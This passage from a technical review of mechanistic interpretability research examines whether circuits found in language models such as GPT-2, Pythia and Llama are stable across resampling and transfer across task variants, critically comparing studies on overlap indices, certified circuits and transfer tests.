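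The researchers tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach an average index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable. The only circuit in the table that meets this threshold has one edge, so the threshold is not much use without minimum standards for size and faithfulness.

### The few edges that keep returning

Even when average overlap is low, nearly every run may select the same few edges. Méloux and colleagues looked for such edges by producing 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, varying the data, scoring method, ablation and pruning together. Of the 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. They report seven edges that appeared in over 80%, but only four of the frequencies they list exceed 80%.

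The most frequent edge runs from the MLP block of layer 10 to the logits and appears in 91.5% of circuits. Hanna and colleagues tested this connection by hand in the original greater-than study. Finding it again under so many settings is good evidence that it is stable on these prompts. The 98.6% of edges that never appeared are also stable in a sense, which an average Jaccard index does not show.

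### A steadier scoring method

Wu and colleagues tested resampling while keeping the wording fixed. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, ran discovery on each set separately for every template, and averaged the six pairwise Jaccard indices. They did this at a range of circuit sizes for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B.

Their conductance-based method, CEAP, matched or beat EAP-IG on overlap in every comparison. Both methods used 200 steps between the corrupted and clean prompts, compared with five in Hanna and colleagues' work, so coarse steps are unlikely to explain EAP-IG's lower scores. CEAP's circuits are also about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so CEAP does not gain overlap by choosing the same edges regardless of the task.

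Some resampling variance therefore comes from the scoring method, and better methods can reduce it. The experiment used only four datasets per task, so it ranks the two methods more reliably than it measures the remaining instability.

### Two groups of agreement sentences

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from circuits for single prompts. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from different templates. They chose a circuit size at which the average circuit missed less than 20% of the model's behaviour, then compared every pair of circuits.

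The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The same grouping appeared when the researchers compared the full ranking of edges on each prompt, so it does not depend on the cut-off. Noise cannot easily explain the result, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

The templates differ, though, in where the noun that decides the verb appears. In six of the fifteen, it is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent", which might continue "likes". In the other nine it comes earlier, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", so the model must carry the noun's number forward to the last token. In the first group, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in their last word. Everything the model computes at earlier positions is identical in both runs, so there is no basis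 for selecting edges that carry information forward from those positions.

This difference may explain the two groups, although the overlap results alone do not establish that. If it does, the model uses different edges for what are arguably different problems, and "rewording" is too weak a term for the change.

The two example sentences come from a pair that Wu and colleagues examined more closely. Their circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, an index of 0.13. The researchers ran each circuit on the other prompt and measured the probability of correct verbs minus the probability of incorrect ones:

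| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The exchange works fairly well in one direction and fails in the other, although the overlap is low in both. The negative score does not prove Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the borrowed circuit pushes the second prompt towards the wrong verb. Edges outside the circuit carry values from the corrupted prompt, which calls for the other form of the verb, so an empty circuit would probably score below zero too. We would need the score on the corrupted prompt to tell whether the circuit pushes towards the wrong verb or just fails to help.

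The researchers also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on the IOI task. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is harder to interpret because even circuits of 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the graph, missed more than 20% of the model's behaviour on average.

### When the same edges matter more

Faithfulness scores vary so widely that they are hard to use for judging these single-prompt circuits. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges was off by 27% of the model's behaviour, while some larger circuits were off by about 8,000%. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually occur where the full model's output barely changes between the corrupted and clean prompts. That change is the score's denominator, so a value near zero inflates the score. This probably also explains Miller and colleagues' IOI outliers.

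They also found that when the change in the model's output is large, the top-ranked edges contribute much more than usual, while the weaker edges contribute only slightly more. When the change is small, the total contribution is spread more evenly across edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of it.

Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling. For example, suppose the top ten edges contribute 0.8 and the rest contribute 0.2 on one prompt, while the same ten contribute 0.2 and the rest 0.1 on another. The top ten account for 80% of the change on the first prompt and 67% on the second. Comparing only which edges were selected cannot detect this mild form of context dependence.

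### Sparse models

If models use different circuits for different templates, training them differently might merge the circuits. Wu and colleagues tested this on models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had released with *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). Training had set most of these models' weights to zero, which makes their task circuits smaller. The models write Python code, so Wu and colleagues used two coding tasks: closing a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, and choosing what follows "else" or "elif".

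All circuits contained about 5.2% of the graph's edges, for which the chance level is about 0.03. The table shows the average overlap between circuits for prompts from different templates:

| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |
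| Sparse, 3.7 million, with sparse activations too | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Among models where only the weights were sparse, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap. But the dense model had more overlap on the quotation mark task than any of the sparse models, and making the activations sparse as well reduced overlap on both tasks. Comparing only sparse models would therefore overstate the benefit of sparsity.

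Overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rose with sparsity, reaching a level comparable to the overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task. Wu and colleagues suggest that sparser models may reuse the same components for unrelated tasks, without using a single algorithm for each task. A simpler cause could be that fewer nonzero weights leave fewer edges that can carry a signal, so circuits of a fixed size have to draw on a smaller pool. Either way, an index of 0.31 is ten times the chance level but is weak evidence that two templates share a mechanism, since unrelated tasks can overlap about as much.

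### Whether a complete task circuit exists

Wu and colleagues conclude from the template results that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task, because different templates activate different circuits and no dataset covers the endless ways to phrase a task. Editing a known circuit would then carry no guarantee of changing the model's behaviour as intended on unseen phrasings.

The warning about editing is sound, but the claim about completeness also requires that new templates keep producing new circuits. Their own agreement data are evidence against this, since fifteen sentence templates, each in a singular and a plural version, produced two main groups in GPT-2 small. If a hundred more templates fell into the same two groups, two circuits might describe the task well. Adding templates and counting how often a new group appears would test this.

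They also argue that a person could solve all the prompts of a task with one procedure, so a model that uses several circuits has learned redundant algorithms and compressed its training data poorly. But a model could run the same algorithm through two different sets of edges, which would be wasteful but still easy to explain.

Wu and colleagues suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would give researchers a practical way to group prompts. It would also make "each task has one circuit" true by definition, so the interesting question would be how many such tasks make up what people call subject-verb agreement.

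### Comparing the scores of all edges

The Jaccard index depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off with a "soft circuit", which keeps every edge and gives it the usual score, the average change in performance over the prompts when the researcher ablates that edge. To compare two soft circuits, Sun ranks the edges in each by score and computes the Spearman correlation $K$ between the rankings. $K$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

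Stability here means consistency across parts of a task. Let $S$ be one way of dividing the task into subtasks, such as sorting addition problems by the number of digits, and let $\mathscr{P}$ be a collection of such divisions. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

$$\inf_{S \in \mathscr{P}} \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim S}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

Here $c_s$ is the soft circuit for subtask $s$. For two subtasks drawn at random, with common subtasks more likely to be drawn, the average correlation between their soft circuits must exceed $\varepsilon$ even for the least favourable division.

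Sun applied the idea to addition in Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 79,000 edges in this graph. Each of the two numbers had one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. When Sun linked subtasks whose correlation was at least 0.6, they formed roughly five families: numbers of equal length, numbers whose lengths differed by one digit, sums with a single-digit second number, sums with a longer first number, and sums with a longer second number. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family.

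The families matched differences in accuracy. The model added more accurately when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. Sun takes this as a sign that the model has not fully learned that order doesn't affect the sum, and suggests that unstable circuits may cause failures to generalise. The paper also reports links between circuit stability and generalisation on Boolean expressions and sports questions, and finds that chain-of-thought prompting can make circuits more stable.

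It is unclear whether dissimilar soft circuits cause low accuracy or result from it. The scores measure performance on the correct answer, so ablating an edge may have smaller or more erratic effects when the model often gets the sum wrong, which could make the soft circuits dissimilar.

Rank correlation also has the opposite weakness to the Jaccard index, because it weights each of the tens of thousands of unimportant edges as heavily as each of the few important ones. If two subtasks agreed perfectly on the top 200 of 79,000 edges and ranked the rest at random, their correlation would be below 0.01. A drop from 0.7 to 0.5 could therefore come entirely from edges with almost no effect. However, Sun found that circuits built from the 200 top-scoring components had many components in common within a family, which partly answers this concern.

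### Keeping only the edges that recur

Instead of measuring instability after the fact, researchers can build circuits only from edges that survive resampling. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the algorithm on what remains, and repeat with new random deletions, 1,000 times in all.
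3. Keep an edge if the evidence shows, with high confidence, that it is selected in more than a fraction $\tau$ of such runs. Leave out all the others.

The resulting circuit comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include its edges would stay the same after any $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change adds, deletes or replaces one prompt and

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

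With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$, this gives 9 changes. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$ it gives 50.

Anani and colleagues tested the method mostly on image classifiers (two ResNets and a vision transformer). The only language model was GPT-2 small, where they used EAP-IG as the underlying algorithm, with 100 prompts per task, and compared the sizes at which circuits reached their best accuracy. Certified circuits solved every IOI prompt with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for plain EAP-IG, and every greater-than prompt with 1% instead of 4%. On a harder version of IOI with added distractions, certified circuits reached 91% accuracy and plain EAP-IG reached 85%, at about the same size. The researchers reported the best of several settings for each task, which somewhat favours their method.

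The larger guarantees for GPT-2 should be treated with caution. Randomly deleting 99% of 100 prompts leaves one prompt on average, and about 37% of the subsets would be empty. An edge must be selected in more than 85–95% of runs, depending on the setting, so whether it qualifies depends on what the algorithm returns when it has no prompts. The guarantee also covers at most 59 changes, while replacing or rewording all 100 prompts can require 100.

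The evidence that certified circuits keep the same structure comes only from image models. Across 40 random seeds, the average overlap was 0.973, but those runs used the same images and differed only in the random deletions. Across different kinds of images, certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones, though results varied widely on one dataset.

This method is promising for finding edges that work on nearly every prompt. Anani and colleagues describe many of the components it removed from image models as spurious, such as neurons that respond to wrists in a circuit for digital watches. But it discards context-dependent edges, as do the stability filters in the BlackboxNLP competition. If each run uses one prompt, an edge that matters on a tenth of the prompts will appear in about a tenth of the circuits, so certification will remove it.

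### Different edges, same work

Two circuits with low overlap may still compute the answer in the same way. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over the course of training. Different attention heads took over some of the roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Each such change would have lowered the Jaccard index between an early and a late circuit. The result shows that different components can perform the same role, but because it compares different sets of weights, it does not show that one trained model switches between equivalent heads from prompt to prompt.

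Circuits with similar faithfulness can still share few edges. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found a 5-edge circuit and a 20-edge circuit with only one edge in common, and these disagreed with the full model on 10% and 11% of prompts. The two circuits could be alternative routes to the same answer. Or both may contribute little, with the ablated remainder of the model producing most of the agreement, as seems likely for the Llama circuits. Checking would require scoring an empty circuit, then testing whether the vectors on one route can replace those on the other.

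High overlap can also overstate how similar two circuits are, because the same edge can carry different content. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, one for the repeated name's identity and one for its position. If the model relied on identity in one template and position in another, the index could still be 1, but erasing only the position signal would break the behaviour only in the second template.

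## Whether a circuit found on some prompts works on others

A transfer test runs a circuit found under one condition on prompts from another, with all edges outside the circuit ablated. If two circuits share few edges but each works on the other's prompts, the small overlap is poor evidence that the model computes the answer differently under the two conditions. If a circuit fails on the other prompts, it lacks something required for those prompts.

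Two large studies using such tests reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with quite different edges perform the same function. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that a circuit for one version of a task often performs poorly on another.

### Circuits for rare and common words

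Bayat Makou and colleagues used a single copying task and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractor words and then the first five words again, and the model must output the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random ones, so there is nothing to match.

In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on counts in the Pythia models' training data. Each band spans a factor of about 3.5 in frequency. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and matched the bands for word length. The fifth condition, the control, draws words from all four bands in proportion to how common each word is.

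They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, using new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models copy correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every frequency band. Pythia-70m is correct only 30% of the time on the rarest words and 67% on the most common, so its results call for more caution.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, own band | Accuracy gain, other bands | Transfer efficiency |
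| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.97 |

The first two columns are average Jaccard indices. Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from repeated runs on the same band. The gap is statistically reliable but tiny. Two circuits from the same band share only 8 to 55 more edges than two from different bands, out of 400 to 3,600 in each circuit. Someone who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words from Pythia-1.4b would get an index of about 0.37 and might conclude that the model processes the two kinds of words differently, even though two runs on the same band would give about 0.39.

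Edges that ACDC selected in only one of the five conditions also varied greatly between runs. Between 87% and 93% of these band-specific edges appeared in just one of the three runs, and about 1% appeared in all three. Of the edges in the universal core, which ACDC selected in all five conditions, 57–82% appeared in all three runs. The core includes most of the previous-token and induction heads that do the copying. Band-specific edges disproportionately involve heads that attend mainly to the first token or spread their attention widely.

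The universal core by itself recovers 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that ACDC selected in three or four of the conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions is therefore too strict. If ACDC selects an edge 80% of the time regardless of the band, that edge appears in all five conditions only 33% of the time, but in at least three 94% of the time.

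### Transfer efficiency

To test whether a band's extra edges help only that band, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the universal core and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition. Transfer efficiency for band $b$ is

$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on } b}$$

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the edges help as much on other bands as on their own, and 0 means they help only on their own. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so the transfer efficiency is 0.733/0.756, or 0.97. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010.

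This figure probably covers every edge in a band's circuit outside the universal core, including many edges that are also in other bands' circuits, although the paper defines the edges as those selected in a single condition. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own band matches, to two decimals, the whole gap between the universal core and the full circuit. But the paper also reports that single-condition edges add almost nothing, and that edges shared by most conditions close the gap.

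That makes the high ratio less surprising, but it does not change the main result. In Pythia-1.4b, whole circuits solve 88% of prompts from their own band and 86% from the others. When any two circuits from the larger models run on the same prompts, they both succeed or both fail on 78–93% of them, and their outcomes match slightly more often when the circuits come from different bands than from the same band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits look specialised but their differences in structure do not correspond to differences in function. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer.

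Pythia-1.4b shows one large asymmetry that is not visible in the averages. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, since ACDC keeps more edges for rare words at the same threshold. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the smaller circuits leave out edges that help with rare words.

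A circuit's own band also has a small accuracy advantage, between 0.016 and 0.029, which is statistically significant in every model. The paper dismisses this as an artefact of resample ablation because it vanishes under zero ablation, but that evidence is weak. Under zero ablation, the extra edges add at most 0.004 to accuracy in the three largest models, which leaves almost no room for an advantage to appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models is larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, though too noisy to be significant. A slight real advantage for the circuit's own band therefore remains possible.

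### Swapping activations between bands

The researchers also tested the model's internal states without using the discovered circuits. They ran two prompts from different bands with different targets, and copied the residual stream at the last token from one run into the other. They checked whether the model output the target of the prompt the activations came from. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands in the four larger models. Swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within a band, and their average success rates differed by at most 0.004.

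However, the best layer is the last one in three of the five models and two layers from the end in the other two. By then the model has mostly selected the target, and the remaining computation is close to the final readout, which uses the same weights for every prompt. The test shows that all bands deliver the answer in the same format, but two quite different routes to the answer could also pass it.

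The bands did differ in how late the model's prediction settled. The researchers measured this with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at each layer into a prediction of the next token. For rare words, the prediction settled 78–90% of the way through the model, compared with 61–72% for common words. The gap was widest in the largest model, and its cause is unknown. Perhaps the same edges act with different strength, which a comparison of selected edges can't detect.

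### A control with two known routes

Finding no specialisation is weak evidence unless the method can detect specialisation when it exists. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case where the model does use two routes. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cue tokens. Under one cue, the model must find the earlier occurrence of a query token and output the token that followed it, the same kind of copying as before. Under the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorised in training.

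Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer broke copying but not recall, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers broke recall but not copying. Only these six went through the circuit pipeline.

This time the circuits failed to transfer. Circuits from repeated runs on the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules averaged 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency was −0.06. A circuit's accuracy on the other rule was 0.58. Guessing would give 0.5, because the test only checks which of two answers scores higher.

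The control shows that the pipeline can detect separate routes, but its two routes are about as separate as possible, with one in the attention heads and the other in the MLP blocks. Detecting separate routes would be much harder in a pretrained model that used most of the same heads for two sentence patterns and changed only a few. The paper acknowledges that the control does not establish whether the pipeline would detect competing mechanisms in pretrained models.

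Several other limits that the authors state matter for context dependence:

- The circuits do not distinguish token positions, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, each circuit would still seem to work on the other band. A separate check found that where edges act differs slightly more between bands than between runs.
- Depending on the model, the transfer test can reliably detect an own-band advantage only if it is at least 0.013 to 0.026.
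- The very rarest words are missing from the main comparison because there were too few of them to match for length.
- All the models come from one family, and frequency is the only property that varied.

### Different versions of the same task

Rai and colleagues varied the prompts and first showed that a faithful circuit need not correspond to a single mechanism. In one of their tasks, entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 in faithfulness on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size, found on an even mix of prompts from the two tasks, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the dedicated circuits.

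Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges came from the two dedicated circuits, with 28% from both, 15% from the addition circuit only and 55% from the entity-binding circuit only. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could not tell that it combined two tasks. The effect appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, but in only seven of nine with plain EAP.

They then made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the type of item. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the expected sampling error. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though not every model could do every task.

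| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transfer both ways, but 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total depends heavily on that task. In sequence completion, which is a form of copying, every circuit worked on every variant in all three models. The two studies therefore agree on copying tasks, which both tested.

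The largest failures occur in entity binding. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. But the eighth box's circuit worked well on questions about the first. Overlap between the circuits also fell steadily as the boxes got further apart.

### Transfer between IOI variants

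The results for GPT-2 small on IOI are especially useful because Rai and colleagues repeated them with exact edge ablation, which does not rely on gradient estimates. The table gives the faithfulness of the borrowed circuit, followed in brackets by that of the variant's own circuit:

| Circuit found on | Tested on | EAP-IG | Exact ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Mary and John … John gave" | "John and Mary … John gave" | 0.52 (0.85) | 0.54 (0.94) |
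| "John and Mary … John gave" | "Mary and John … John gave" | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.93 (0.87) |
| Two names | Three names | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.77 (1.06) |
| Three names | Two names | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.95 (0.94) |
| Two names | Both names repeated | 0.61 (0.56) | 0.95 (0.92) |
| Both names repeated | Two names | 0.55 (0.73) | 0.94 (0.94) |
| Names | "Person X" and "Person Y" | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.62 (0.90) |
| "Person X" and "Person Y" | Names | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.94) |

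With both methods, circuits transfer well between name orders in only one direction. Under exact ablation, the circuit for "John and Mary" works on either order, but the circuit for "Mary and John" loses over a third of its faithfulness on the other order. This resembles the name-order effect in the original IOI circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, each order's circuit, when tested on the other order, scored within 0.04 of that order's own circuit.

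The circuit found on prompts with three names also works on prompts with two, but the circuit found on two-name prompts does worse on three-name prompts. In the three-name prompts, two people give the drink and the answer is the third name. This is the harder task, so its circuit unsurprisingly covers the easier one too.

When both names occur twice, EAP-IG shows a one-way failure that exact ablation does not, probably because of how EAP-IG estimates edge effects. Plain EAP does even worse. Six of its seven GPT-2 circuits scored below 0.3 on their own prompts, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from them.

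The clearest evidence for two mechanisms comes from replacing names with letters. Circuits found on either version of the prompt fail on the other with both methods, and they also fail in both directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rai and colleagues classify the replacement as a change of vocabulary, but it also changes the prompt's structure. The new prompt ends "gave a drink to Person", and the word "Person" has already appeared three times, each time followed by a letter. The model could therefore find the candidate letters by ordinary sequence copying, which it can't do when the prompt ends in "to".

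A circuit can also have a high pooled score but fail on some of the prompts. The two-name dataset supposedly mixes both name orders. With exact ablation, the circuit found on it scored 0.94 on the mixed test prompts and 0.95 on "John and Mary" prompts, but only 0.57 on "Mary and John" prompts. The second order evidently contributes very little to the mixed score.

### What counts as a failed transfer

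The two studies also measure failure differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues look at how much accuracy a circuit loses on new prompts, while Rai and colleagues test whether it does worse on the new prompts than the circuit found on them.

One of the copying experiments shows how much this matters. The Pythia researchers removed the ten distractor words and found a new circuit in Pythia-160m:

| Circuit found on | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with distractors |
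| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |

The rows show that each circuit keeps 96–97% of its accuracy on the other prompts, so the paper reports a transfer efficiency of 96.7%. In the last column, though, the transferred circuit is 12 points worse than the circuit found on that column's prompts. This would probably count as one-way transfer under the other study's criterion.

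The choice of comparison can even reverse which direction fails. With EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, the "Mary and John" circuit keeps 88% of its faithfulness on the other name order (0.52/0.59), while the "John and Mary" circuit keeps only 65% (0.55/0.85). If each circuit is instead compared with the target's own circuit, the first direction fails (0.52/0.85) and the second succeeds (0.55/0.59), because the "Mary and John" circuit is weak on both name orders. With exact ablation, both comparisons agree, so that result is more convincing.

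Rai and colleagues also count any shortfall larger than sampling error as a failure, however small. Two arithmetic pairs therefore count as one-way failures, although no borrowed arithmetic circuit fell more than 0.03 short. The Pythia study treats an own-band advantage of about that size as functionally irrelevant.

Seven pairs fail in both directions, but in three of them the borrowed circuit still recovers over 90% of the model's behaviour in at least one direction. One borrowed circuit scored 0.96 and counted as a failure because the target's own circuit scored 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to the full model. The other four pairs, which fail substantially, are the letter prompts in each of the three models and the first and eighth boxes in Llama-3.1-8B.

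Rai and colleagues' estimate of sampling error also leaves out any variation from running discovery again, because they resampled the test prompts but kept each circuit fixed. This variation may be large in GPT-2 small. On four of the six other variants, the "John and Mary" circuit beat the circuit EAP-IG found for that variant, twice by 0.33. This could not happen if discovery reliably found the best circuit for each variant. The Pythia study did compare repeated discovery runs, and their circuits performed almost equally well on each other's prompts.

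Overlap does not predict transfer well in either study. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap index of 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset scored 0.58. Within each Pythia model, overlap and transfer were nearly uncorrelated.

### The same heads with extra inputs

A circuit can fail on a new variant because the model uses a different mechanism there, or because the same mechanism needs a few more inputs. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) supports the second possibility for IOI. It studied two variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the name that is the correct answer appears two or three times. By patching one group of heads after another, from the Name Mover Heads back to the Previous Token Heads, it found that both variants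 reuse all the heads and edges of the original circuit. Its circuits have 110 edges for the original task, 120 for DoubleIO and 130 for TripleIO.

The Jaccard index between the original circuit and the DoubleIO circuit is therefore 110/120, or 0.92. Rai and colleagues also used prompts that repeat both names, which appear to have the same structure as the DoubleIO prompts, but the circuits EAP-IG found for them overlapped with the ordinary two-name circuit by less than 0.6. This is probably because the hand analysis tested whether the heads in a known circuit still mattered, whereas the automatic search started afresh each time and could pick other edges.

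The ten new edges belong to the extra occurrence of the name, so they exist because this circuit distinguishes token positions. In a graph without positions, some of them might not count as new.

However, the original explanation may not hold even when the same heads are reused. It says that the heads discard the repeated name, which doesn't determine an answer when both names occur twice. GPT-2 small still answers 68% of such prompts correctly, compared with about 99% of ordinary ones. Either the heads follow a subtler rule than the original explanation describes, or other cues help them.

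Adversarial evaluation searches for the inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree most, to find failures that an average score hides. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which found that the IOI circuit can fail systematically even on benign inputs. They add that many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Adversarial evaluation is more demanding than testing transfer between variants, because a circuit can do well on average in every variant and still fail on particular prompts.

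### Grouping prompts before discovery

If prompts differ in mechanism, one remedy is to sort them before looking for a circuit. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge separately on every prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, record the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
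4. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

The method needs no labels for the prompts, so it could find groups that a researcher would not have thought of. On mixtures of tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method split a mixture of IOI and sequence completion into seven clusters, whose circuits generally worked on their own task and scored near zero on the other. Circuits from random groups of prompts worked about equally well on everything.

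Within a single task, the results are more mixed. The clusters separated the two variants in all seven pairs that fail to transfer both ways, but the resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in only four of those pairs and a weaker one in another. Random groups showed such a division in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to fix the number of clusters in advance for these tests, because the automatic choice produced too many.

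The clusters alone are not strong evidence of separate mechanisms, because prompts with different wording can have different edge scores even when the model does the same thing. The researchers therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses, which can be tested by checking whether each cluster's circuit fails on prompts outside that cluster.

### Consistent or specific

All these tests check whether a circuit works across prompts for the same task. A circuit could pass because it contains components that the model needs for almost any text. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore measured whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same components recur from prompt to prompt, and specific, meaning that removing a circuit harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

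They used six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt they took the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit then consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as the units. The results with EAP-IG were:

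| Unit | Median share of each prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are thus very consistent but not very specific, and neuron circuits are the reverse. A second attribution method gave a similar contrast, with a gap of 5.4 points for heads and MLP blocks and 26.8 points for neurons.

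The low specificity is partly due to EAP-IG selecting mostly MLP blocks, which make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits in the two Gemma models. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit with 10% of the components has about 23. The typical circuit therefore contains most of the model's MLP blocks, and ablating that many would probably ruin performance on any task.

There are exceptions. The components in the addition circuit that another task's circuit lacked accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. The neuron circuit for IOI had no effect on IOI.

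The figure for neurons may be low because the model uses different neurons for different prompts, or because the ranking of hundreds of thousands of neurons is noisy. The few neurons that do recur still matter a great deal, since ablating them causes the large drop in accuracy. An MLP block can therefore appear in every prompt's circuit while using mostly different neurons each time. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a larger set of more interpretable units, behaved much like neurons.

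These findings seem to conflict with the poor transfer between tasks that Rai and colleagues report, possibly because Li and Subramani removed whole components while Rai and colleagues kept only selected edges. Two tasks can need the same MLP blocks but different connections between those blocks. Removing the blocks then harms both tasks, while keeping only one task's connections fails on the other. Shared components are therefore weak evidence that two tasks share an algorithm.

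### One circuit or many

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Changing the frequency of random words leaves every word in the same position with the same role, so the same matching procedure can solve the task in every frequency band. Changing the sentence can alter how many candidates there are, where the answer is, and what clues the last token provides. A model might use extra edges to handle these changes, so there is little reason to expect the two manipulations to give the same result.

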